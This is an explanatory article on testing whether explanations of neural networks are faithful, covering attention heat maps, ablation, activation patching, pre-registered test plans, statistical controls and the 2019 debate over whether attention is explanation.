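# How to test whether an explanation of a neural network is faithful: attention weights, other internal variables and human plausibility

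## Explanations, faithfulness and plausibility

A neural network turns an input into an output through many steps of arithmetic, and people can't understand the intermediate numbers just by looking at them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what such networks compute and why, have built many methods for producing explanations, which are short accounts, in colours, diagrams or words, of why a model gave a particular output. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes the computation that produced the output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. It can have either property without the other. People can see directly only whether an explanation convinces them, so its faithfulness has to be tested separately.

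A sentiment model sorts reviews into positive and negative. Suppose it classifies the invented film review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" as positive. Someone who asks why might get any of four explanations.

An attention heat map shades each word of the review by its attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that governs how one part of the model mixes information from different words. Suppose "superb" has the largest weight and is therefore shaded darkest. The weights themselves are reliable, because software copies them directly from the model. But most people who look at the map also conclude from the size of its weight that "superb" did most to make the output positive, and that conclusion may be wrong.

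A highlight marks some input words as important, here "acting" and "superb", but does not describe the inside of the model. It implies that the model's prediction depends on these words. This could mean that the model would no longer call the review positive without them, or that it would still call the review positive given only them. One can be true while the other is false, and the marked words alone do not show which one the explanation's author means.

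A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that, according to its discoverer, carries out a given behaviour. For this review, a proposed circuit might include a component in an early layer that copies the favourable sense of "superb" to the position of the full stop, and a component in a later layer that carries it from there to the place where the model classifies the review. This claim can be wrong in more ways than the highlight, because it could identify the right word but the wrong route.

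Finally, an explanation can be a written reason, such as "The reviewer has doubts about the plot, but the praise for the acting outweighs them." If this describes the model, then its computation represents both the complaint and the praise and includes a step that weighs one against the other. A model that reacted to "superb" and ignored everything before the comma in the review would have given the same output. The explanation would then be false of the model, even though it describes the review well.

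In each case, an experimenter can test an explanation claim, which is a statement, precise enough to be wrong, about why the model produced the output. The four claims may disagree. For example, "thin" played a part in the decision according to the written reason but not according to the highlight.

### Why a convincing explanation can be the worst kind

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds models of text. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". They concede that nobody has said exactly what a model's reasoning process is. The definition of faithfulness is easier to work with if we read "reasoning process" as "the computation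 that produced the output".

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives two extreme examples of how faithfulness and plausibility can differ. A printout of every weight in the model would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince nobody. If a researcher instead asked people which words they would rely on and presented their answer as the explanation of the model, it would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. Developers do something close to this when they train a separate text generator on explanations that people have written. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this approach is meant to produce plausible explanations and does not guarantee faithful ones.

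An odd-looking explanation doesn't prove much either. If a highlight marked "the" and "is" in the film review, Lyu and colleagues would see two possibilities: the model may really rely on those words because of some accident of its training data, or it may rely on "superb" and the highlight is wrong. Examining the highlight more closely will not show which is true.

Jacovi and Goldberg use a courtroom example to argue for keeping faithfulness and plausibility separate. A judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst-case scenario. Suppose the explanation cites earlier convictions, but the score depended on the defendant's postcode. An explanation that made no sense would have made the judge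 wary, whereas this one gives the judge a respectable reason to rely on a score that was based on something else.

Consumer credit law raises the same problem. A lender in the United States that refuses someone a loan must send a notice with the principal reasons, and some lenders now make these decisions with models too complex to inspect. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) interprets both the regulation and the purposes of the law behind it as requiring reasons that accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. On this reading, the law requires a faithful explanation, and a reason that merely satisfies the applicant is not enough.

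### Keeping human opinion out of the test

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people, even experts, cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because they do not know what the model computed. If they did, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to train or grade against. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg do not discuss one exception, a small model whose workings someone has deliberately built in and therefore knows. A person can grade explanations of such a model by comparing them with the known mechanism, regardless of how convincing they sound.

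They exclude human-provided labels on similar grounds. An explanation method should work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Suppose the sentiment model had called the film review negative. A faithful explanation would point to whatever produced the error, perhaps the word "thin". Anyone who scored that explanation against the correct label, or against the words a human reader thinks decisive, would give it a low score even though it was accurate. Labels reflect what people think the model *should* do, so a test that uses them partly measures plausibility.

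Better performance by users doesn't show that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every explanation would be false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats helping people reach their goal as a separate quality, called utility.

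Some researchers hope to avoid this difficulty by designing models that are interpretable from the start, so that no separate method has to explain them afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that should not be trusted until it has passed the same tests as any other explanation. Their example is attention, which several authors had treated as a built-in explanation of the model's reasons. By 2020, researchers were disputing whether it was one.

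### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Much of the work that Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and used a counter-example to show that some method lacked it. They consider this unproductive because the result is known in advance. An explanation is much smaller than the computation it approximates, so it leaves information out. There are also fewer possible explanations than possible computations, so some different computations must share an explanation. The explanation will therefore diverge from the model on some inputs. A search for such inputs will succeed against almost any method whose explanations a human could read, so it does not help anyone choose between methods.

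They ask for a standard that would let a researcher call a method faithful enough to be useful, and they suggest two ways to grade faithfulness. The first is by model and task, since a method might do well on film reviews and badly on question answering. The second is by region of the input space, down to a single input, so that a researcher may still have some confidence in a method's explanation of one review even if the method is known to fail on other inputs.

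They left the scale for others to devise, and the main weakness of their proposal is the lack of an agreed one. Shanklin and colleagues show that accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Saying that one explanation is more faithful than another therefore means little without naming the test, and every test rests on assumptions about how to interpret the explanation. The graded view still seems the better starting point, because a yes-or-no standard also needs a test and discards most of what the test measures.

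### One attention head, step by step

The heat map and the circuit both involve attention heads, so judging either requires some idea of what a head does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describe this in essentially the same way.

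A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones. Every layer adds its output to this vector, and later layers read from it. An attention head moves information between positions. Suppose a head is working at position *i*, say the full stop at the end of the review.

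1. The head multiplies the residual stream vector at position *i* by a matrix to obtain a query, and the vector at each available position *j* by another matrix to obtain a key. It then multiplies query and key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by a constant. The result is a score for each position *j*.
2. A function with the name softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are all positive and add up to 1.
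3. A third matrix turns the vector at each position *j* into a value vector, the content that the head can copy from there. The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds them all up.
4. The output matrix converts this sum back to the size of the residual stream. The result is the head output, and the model adds it to the residual stream at position *i*.

As a formula:

$$
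h_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big) W_O, \qquad
a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad
s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}
$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream vectors at positions *i* and *j* at the start of the layer, written as rows of $d$ numbers. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices that produce the query, key and value vectors. Each reduces $d$ numbers to $d_h$, the working size of the head, which is often 64 or 128. The sign $\top$ turns a row into a column, so the product of query and key is a single number. $s_{ij}$ is the score, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and *m* runs over the same positions as *j*. The output matrix $W_O$ maps $d_h$ numbers back to $d$, and $h_i$ is the head output. The condition $j \le i$ applies to models that read from left to right, such as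 the GPT family; in models that read the whole text at once, *j* runs over every position. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) still gives the same equation and mentions that the equation leaves out a rescaling of the vectors before each layer and the signal that tells the model the order of the tokens.

Suppose the head at the full stop can draw on only three positions, "superb", "thin" and "the", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose also that each value vector is a single number, with positive numbers pushing towards a positive verdict: 0.5 for "superb", −4 for "thin" and 0 for "the". The weighted sum is about −0.65. "Superb" would be by far the darkest word on a heat map of the weights, but the head pushes the verdict towards negative. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that queries and keys determine which positions a head copies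 from, and that this choice is separable from the content it copies.

Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel and adds their outputs to the residual stream. The layer's feed-forward network then takes the new vector as input and adds its own output. By the middle of the network, the vector at the position of "superb" holds whatever earlier layers have added there, so an attention weight on that position is no longer just a weight on the word. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final residual stream vector by one more matrix to get a raw score for each possible answer.

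### From correlation to intervention

Suppose a researcher runs thousands of reviews through the model and finds that a certain attention head gives high weight to words of praise whenever the output is positive. This could be because the head causes the output. The finding fits equally well if an earlier layer detects praise, draws the head's attention to the word, and pushes the output up by a separate route. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make it their central complaint about the field that researchers observe an association and report it as a cause.

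The same caution applies to information that researchers can extract from a model's internal vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report that studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many kinds of such information, and warn that researchers need to think carefully about what they can conclude from its presence. Lyu and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between the information a model encodes and the information it uses. For example, a translation model may encode the grammar of a sentence without using it to translate.

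A stable correlation may be enough to predict how a model will respond to new inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) pursues this aim and makes no claim about what an intervention would do. It draws on the example of genetics, where correlational studies can link an inherited trait such as red hair to tolerance of painkillers. But explaining the film review example means saying why the model produced this output, which requires ruling out the rival explanation about the earlier layer.

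An intervention can show whether a variable influences the output. The experimenter sets the variable to a chosen value, in the input or inside the model, and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. Deleting "superb" from the review is an intervention on the input. Setting one head's attention weight on "superb" to zero, with the text unchanged, is an intervention inside the model. If the output changes, the variable influenced it, because the experimenter changed nothing else. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, value this check because it does not depend on the explanation. If the explanation is wrong, the change it predicts fails to appear. They also grant that the check takes too much labour to apply to everything a large model does. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the result supports the statement that changing this variable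 changes the output under the conditions of the test, but does not establish that the variable is *the* mechanism or that other inputs would behave alike.

Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's specific contribution. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes the purpose of ablation as "deleting" particular causal pathways. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zero, an average over many inputs, or a value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Replacing a head's output with its average over many reviews keeps what the head contributes to reviews in general and removes only its response to this one. A fall in the positive score is then evidence of necessity,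 meaning that the output changes when the cited part is removed.

Patching copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. The experimenter might run the model on the review with "dreadful" in place of "superb", save one head's output, and substitute it for that head's output in a run on the original review. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this to zero or average ablation because it is more selective. A head's output may also carry the information that the text is in English or that it is a film review. Ablation can disturb all of this, whereas the two runs here differ only in the verdict on the acting. Copying from the altered review into the original shows which components are necessary for the original answer, and copying in the other direction shows which are sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. For example, if the positive verdict requires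 two heads at once, corrupting either one will break it, but restoring only one will do nothing.

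## How to state a faithfulness test before running it

An experimenter who tests an explanation has to decide what to change in the model, what to put in its place, what to measure and which inputs to use. Competent people make different choices, and the verdict can depend on those choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much it does, using GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, and a standard task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale searched for the circuit responsible for this behavior under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how widely the contributions are spread.

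Two combinations of settings gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common in the late layers. This result covers only one model and one task, and much of the disagreement comes from circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale held size fixed and left it out of the statement, disagreement fell to 27.1%. Even so, an analyst who tried several settings and reported only one could have defended either answer.

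Before the main run, Mahale guarded against this by publicly recording the plan, thresholds and decision rules, and by drafting two abstracts, one for each outcome. Psychologists adopted the same practice, called pre-registration, after flexible analysis had led to many published false positives.

### The parts of a stated test

A complete plan has nine parts, and each involves a choice.

1. Write the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false. "This head matters for the answer" is too loose, since almost any result would fit it.
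2. Name the variable. A head's attention weights, its value vectors and its output are different variables, and changing one does not test a claim about another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists a mismatch between claim and measurement among the field's main errors, for instance when a researcher finds that a model encodes a concept and reports that the model computes it.
3. Choose the intervention. The experimenter can remove the variable's contribution, keep it and remove everything else, or alter it along a single path. The kind of claim decides which.
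4. Choose the replacement value: zero, an average or a value from another input. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that the same automatic method had found, and checked which of the two performed the task better on new prompts. In one pool of circuits, the faithfulness score favoured the worse circuit in 24.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other inputs, and in 46.2% when they were averages.
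5. Choose the outcome. Whether the model changes its answer is a crude measure, because a strong preference can shrink to almost nothing before the answer changes. The logit difference registers the shrinkage, and anything that raises both answers equally cancels out. In Mahale's study the choice of measure affected the final statement more than any other setting, though fixing it still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement.
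6. Define the set of inputs, including any exclusions, such as prompts that the model already gets wrong. The inputs that suggested the claim should not be among them.
7. Choose a control. Almost any damage to a model changes its output somewhat, so the experimenter repeats the intervention on randomly chosen parts of the same kind and size: random heads for a head, random word sets for a highlight, random circuits for a circuit.
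8. Set the threshold, meaning the smallest effect that would bear out the claim and the certainty required. Certainty usually takes the form of a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if only chance were at work. With enough inputs even a trivial effect gets a tiny p-value, so the plan needs a minimum size as well.
9. Write down the result that would refute the claim, and the results that would leave it open. If no possible result would refute the claim, the experiment is not a test of it.

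### Five kinds of claim

The sentence "this part explains the output" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own intervention.

| Kind of claim | Meaning | Intervention that fits | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The output changes without this part | Replace the part's contribution and leave the rest alone | The output barely changes |
| Sufficiency | This part alone preserves the output | Keep the part and replace everything else | The output changes |
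| Direction of effect | More of this variable pushes the output one way | Raise the variable, then lower it | The output moves the other way, or stays put |
| Route | The effect travels through a particular later component | Change only what that component receives from the part | The output barely changes, although changing the part everywhere alters it |
| Exclusivity | Nothing else in the model produces the effect | Replace this part, then other parts in turn | The effect survives without this part, or also depends on another |

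*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a tiny network in which tests of necessity and sufficiency give different results. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals the input. Setting one unit to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still copies the input. Each unit is therefore sufficient, but neither is necessary. A researcher who tested only sufficiency would give a perfect score to A alone, to B alone and to both together, and could publish any of the three as the explanation. A researcher who tested only the removal of A would wrongly conclude that A has no influence, because setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1.

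Real language models contain backups of this kind, and other pathways sometimes make up for an ablated component. This makes exclusivity the hardest of the five claims to establish. One counterexample refutes it, but confirming it would mean checking every other part of the model, alone and in combination.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) ran separate statistical tests on six published circuits to check whether each circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Circuits built into a model by hand came close to meeting all three criteria fully, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

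### A specimen test

In this invented example, a researcher studying a model with 144 heads notices that one head attends strongly to "Mary" when the model completes the sentence about the shop. The researcher claims that this head makes the model answer "Mary" because it attends to that name.

The claim to test is that the head's attention pattern is necessary, so that without it the model would prefer "Mary" to "John" much less strongly. The variable is the attention pattern, which the researcher will replace while leaving the value vectors unchanged. The replacement comes from a run on the same sentence with a third name in its second half ("Alice gave a drink to"), so the head has no cue to favour either Mary or John. A sentence in which Mary gave the drink would be a worse choice, because the head would then favour John, and the result would mix the loss of support for "Mary" with new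 support for "John".

The outcome is the logit difference, here the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for the rival name, averaged over 200 prompts the researcher has not seen. "Mary" is the right answer in every prompt, while the rival name, the place and the object vary. As a control, the researcher will do the same to 50 heads drawn at random from the other 143. The claim counts as supported if the whole 95% interval for the percentage fall in the logit difference lies above 30% and the p-value is below 0.05. It counts as refuted if the whole interval lies below 30%, and any other result is inconclusive.

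The logit difference falls from 3.0 to 1.8. That is a fall of 1.2, or 40%. To get the interval, the researcher repeatedly draws 200 prompts from the 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the fall each time; the middle 95% of the results run from 34% to 46%. None of the 50 random heads produces a fall of 40% or more. The p-value is

$$
p = \frac{b+1}{w+1} = \frac{0+1}{50+1} = \frac{1}{51} \approx 0.02
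$$

where $w$ is the number of random heads and $b$ is the number of them that do at least as much as the named head. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this formula is exact under certain conditions. The added 1 stands for the named head itself. Without it the p-value would be zero, which would mean that a random head could never do as well, and a sample of 50 cannot show that. Phipson and Smyth complain in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) that many software packages nevertheless return zeros. With 50 controls, 1/51 is the smallest p-value available, however strong the effect.

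The formula also assumes that, if the claim is false, the named head is no different from one drawn at random. That assumption is doubtful if the researcher found the head by searching for the largest effect, because some head will rank first even if the claim is false. This is another reason for the 30% threshold, which the top-ranked head could easily fail to reach.

The result supports the claim that, on prompts like these, the head's attention pattern is necessary for about 40% of the model's preference for "Mary", which is more than a typical head's pattern contributes. It does not fully support the original wording. The logit difference is still 1.8 after the replacement, so the model still prefers "Mary" on average. The researcher also replaced the whole pattern, not just the weight on "Mary". To test the words "because it attends to that name", the researcher would have to change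 that weight and share out the difference among the other positions. The experiment did not test whether the head's pattern is sufficient, by what route the head affects the output, or what it copies from the position of "Mary". It also did not establish that the effect is exclusive to this head, because 93 heads were not tested. Results might differ for other names and other kinds of sentence.

### Three assumptions behind existing tests

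Few of the faithfulness tests published by 2020 came with a plan like this. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions that the tests relied on. They did not endorse these assumptions, all of which have counterexamples.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. On this basis, researchers have called an explanation method unfaithful when it explains two models differently although their predictions agree. They have also graded explanations that are themselves small models, such as decision trees, by how often their decisions match the original model's. But two programs can always give the same answer and compute it differently. For example, one can decide whether a number is even by looking at its last digit, and another by dividing it by two and checking the remainder. A faithful method should explain these programs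 differently. If one were used as an explanation of the other, its decisions would match perfectly, but it would misdescribe how the other program reaches them.

The prediction assumption is that, on similar inputs, a model gives similar outputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers rely on it when they change an input slightly, confirm that the output stays the same, and rate an explanation as less faithful if it changes. Consider a lending model that approves anyone who earns over £50,000 and, failing that, anyone who owns a house. Two almost identical homeowners, one earning £50,100 and the other £49,900, both get the loan, but the first gets it because of income and the second because of the house, so an accurate explanation has to differ between them. Jacovi and Goldberg add that such tests are hard to apply to text, because a word can't be changed by a very small amount.

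The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently of the rest. Heat maps and highlights depend on it because they give each word a single shade. The assumption fails for the phrase "not bad". Alone, "bad" pushes a sentiment model towards a negative verdict, but after "not" it may push the model towards a positive one, so no single number describes the word's contribution.

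The specimen test compares a model with itself before and after an intervention, so it needs neither the model assumption nor the prediction assumption. People can still assume linearity when they read the result. Suppose another head's pattern, tested separately, accounts for 35% of the logit difference. We can add this to the first head's 40% and conclude that the two account for 75% only if the heads work independently, and in a network with backups they may not.

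### Stability without faithfulness in a voice-spoofing detector

The prediction assumption makes stability look like evidence of faithfulness. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, tested stability and faithfulness separately on a detector of fake voices. The detector has to catch both synthetic speech and replayed recordings of a real speaker. It takes 152 acoustic measurements of a recording, sorts them into six groups and lets each group attend to 13 layers of a large speech model. The attention weights form a six-by-13 map that looks like a guide to which layers the detector relies on.

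Won zeroed one layer at a time on the attention path and recorded how much the detector's error rate rose. If the attention map is faithful, zeroing the layers with the most attention should raise the error rate most. For replayed recordings, the rank correlation between attention and the rise in error rate across the 13 layers was 0.62 (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech it was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is indistinguishable from zero with so few layers.

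The map was stable in both cases. Won recalculated it from 200 random resamples of the recordings, and the resulting maps correlated at 0.99 on average, with the largest weight in the same cell every time. This shows that the detector distributes its attention in much the same way whichever recordings are averaged, but not whether its decision depends on the layers that receive the attention. Won's explanation is that attention weights control how information enters a combined vector, while a later classifier determines how much that information counts. The results of another intervention are consistent with this. Removing the entire contribution of the acoustic measurements raised the error rate on replays from 2.00% to 2.76%, but lowered it on synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%.

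Won concludes that the map can be trusted for replays but not for synthetic speech. The second conclusion is less certain because neighbouring layers of the speech model carry overlapping information, so removing one may have little effect even if the detector uses it. Won concedes that the experiment cannot distinguish an unfaithful map from an intervention that isn't sensitive enough to detect the effect, so the result for synthetic speech is inconclusive by the specimen's rules.

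The conclusion about replays is also limited, because the interventions used a 2019 collection made under controlled conditions, on which the detector rarely errs. On replays from real rooms, collected in 2021, its error rate is about 40%. Won did not test the map on those recordings, and the detector may use its layers quite differently when it fails so often.

### Many tests and new inputs

When a researcher runs many tests, some will succeed by luck. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) shows that 60 tests at a threshold of 0.05 produce about three false positives if there is no real effect. In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated the problem by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. Without a correction for the number of tests, the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to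 the emotions in the pictures.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false positive. Won's two correlations would each need a p-value of 0.025 or less, and the replay result of 0.03 narrowly misses. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient because it limits the expected share of findings that are false. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold equal to its rank divided by the number of tests, times the chosen rate. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as a finding, as do all the smaller ones. With two tests and a rate of 0.05, the thresholds are 0.025 and 0.05, so Won's 0.03 and 0.35 both fail. The evidence that attention was faithful for replays is therefore only suggestive.

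*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies this kind of control to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's internal vectors into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. The paper selects 129 features at a rate of 10% and suggests reporting that at most 10% of them are false positives. That claim is slightly too strong, because the guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions of the study, and any one list may contain a higher share of false positives.

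Suppose the researcher in the specimen had tested all 144 heads. About seven would pass at 0.05 by luck, and the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.00035. With 50 random controls, no head could reach that threshold, however large its effect. It takes less computation to search on one set of prompts, pick one head, and test only that head on new prompts, which leaves just one test to count. New prompts also remove a bias, because the head that scores highest in a search usually does so partly by luck with those prompts. But if the new prompts use the same form of sentence as the old ones, the test can't show whether the claim holds only for that form.

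### Checks on a model with random weights

Random heads show what the same intervention does elsewhere in the trained model. Another control is a model with random weights, which shows what an explanation method produces when the model has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this check to maps that shade the pixels said to matter to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels, which a network can memorise without learning anything true about the images. Any map that describes what the classifier has learned should change in both experiments.

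Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that doesn't use a classifier. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, so anyone judging the maps by eye would have missed that the signs of the values no longer matched the original. These signs show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer.

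The result of such a check also depends on the inputs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label, and this time Guided Backpropagation passed.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. The usual score for a feature measures how well a language model, given a short description of the feature, can tell where in a text the feature is active. In many settings, including the largest model, these scores were similar for trained and random models, but the features differed. In the later layers, features from trained models responded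 to a wider range of words, while those from random models responded to only one or a few.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Autoencoders with parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On causal editing, which tests whether changing a feature produces a precise change in the model, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. An intervention is therefore no safeguard unless the experimenter compares its score with a random control's.

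A score that a random model can match is not evidence about what the trained model has learned, though the explanation may still be true. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still passes on structure from its text, and an autoencoder may describe that structure correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the specimen's formula to turn this check into a p-value, with random models in place of random heads. In one experiment, simple classifiers read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, an older language model, much better than chance. They did not do significantly better at any layer than the same classifiers on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The paper calls this kind of check a low bar. Passing it shows that an explanation depends on what the model learned, but the explanation can still describe the computation wrongly.

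### Wording the verdict

The report of a result should repeat the terms of the plan, so that readers can see which claim, intervention and inputs it covers. For the specimen, a supported claim might read:

> "Replacing this head's attention pattern cut the model's preference for 'Mary' by 40% (95% interval 34 to 46; threshold 30) on 200 new prompts. The same replacement in each of 50 random heads had a smaller effect (p = 0.02). On prompts of this kind, the pattern is necessary to that degree. We did not test whether it is sufficient, by what route it acts, or whether other heads do the same."

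Suppose instead that the fall had been 12%, with an interval from 8 to 16. The claim as stated would then be false, though the head might still play some part:

> "Replacing this head's attention pattern cut the model's preference for 'Mary' by 12% (95% interval 8 to 16). This refutes the claim that the pattern is necessary for at least 30% of the preference on these prompts. The head may still contribute, and other heads may have made up for the loss."

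A fall of 28%, with an interval from 19 to 37, would settle nothing:

> "The interval includes our threshold of 30%, so the test neither supports nor refutes the claim. A larger set of prompts could decide it."

The control can also leave a claim open. If the fall were 40% but 12 of the 50 random heads did as much, the p-value would be 13/51, or about 0.25:

> "The preference fell by more than our threshold, but replacing the pattern of a random head often lowered it just as much. We cannot tell whether this head has a special role or whether the model is sensitive to any such change."

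In Won's experiment on synthetic speech, the intervention itself may have been too weak, and an inconclusive report should mention that:

> "We found no evidence that attention tracks the importance of layers for synthetic speech. Removing one layer at a time may be too blunt to reveal it, so we do not conclude that the map is unfaithful."

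## Do attention weights explain a classifier's prediction? The experiments of 2019

By 2019 many researchers explained a text classifier's predictions by shading each word according to its attention weight. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice and concluded that the shading mostly doesn't explain the prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently found that attention is a noisy guide to what matters for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had not proved their case, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what "explanation" means. The models in all three papers are of a kind that is no longer widely used, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

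### Recurrent classifiers with one attention layer

The standard model in this dispute was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector as it goes. It read each text in both directions, so the vector it produced for each word, called a hidden state, could hold information from anywhere in the text. A single attention layer then gave each hidden state a weight and averaged them all in those proportions. A final layer turned the average into a prediction. For a model with two classes,

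$$
\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Big)
$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at word *t*, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, $\theta$ is a learned vector, and $\sigma$ turns a raw score into a probability. The right-hand side shows that the raw score is a weighted average of the scores that the hidden states would get separately. Suppose every hidden state in a review would score between −5 and −4. Then no choice of weights can lift the total above −4, and the review stays negative whatever the attention layer does.

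A finding that an LSTM hardly needs its attention weights is weak evidence about transformers, which depend on attention much more heavily. A transformer has many attention heads in many layers, and nothing else in it moves information between positions, whereas an LSTM has already mixed information from different words before attention is applied. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) trained both kinds of model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, first with normal attention and then with all attention weights set equal. Equal weights lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 66.7% to 65.9%, and that of DistilBERT, a small transformer, from 77.9% to 59.9%. Some of DistilBERT's drop may have occurred because it had already learned to use normal attention in its earlier training.

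### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains predictions, its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used two such measures, the gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when the input at one word changes slightly, and they calculated it with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the model is run again without the word.

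They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of word pairs in a text that both measures put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. Their main example is a negative film review containing the phrase "a waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its attention fell mostly on "waste". Tau between attention and the gradient was 0.29 for this review, which means the two measures put about 65% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

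The averages for whole datasets were similar. Ranges cover the different classes or subtasks.

| Dataset | Task | Tau with gradient | Tau with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey | 0.11–0.18 | 0.08–0.16 |
| CNN | Fill in a name from a news story | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| bAbI | Questions about very short stories | 0.25–0.32 | 0.24–0.35 |
| Diabetes | Diagnosis from hospital notes | 0.31–0.36 | 0.24–0.29 |
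| SST | Sentiment of a sentence | 0.31–0.37 | 0.27–0.28 |
| SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.33–0.39 | 0.41–0.44 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of a film review | 0.34–0.36 | 0.30–0.33 |
| AG News | World or business news | 0.40–0.41 | 0.33–0.39 |
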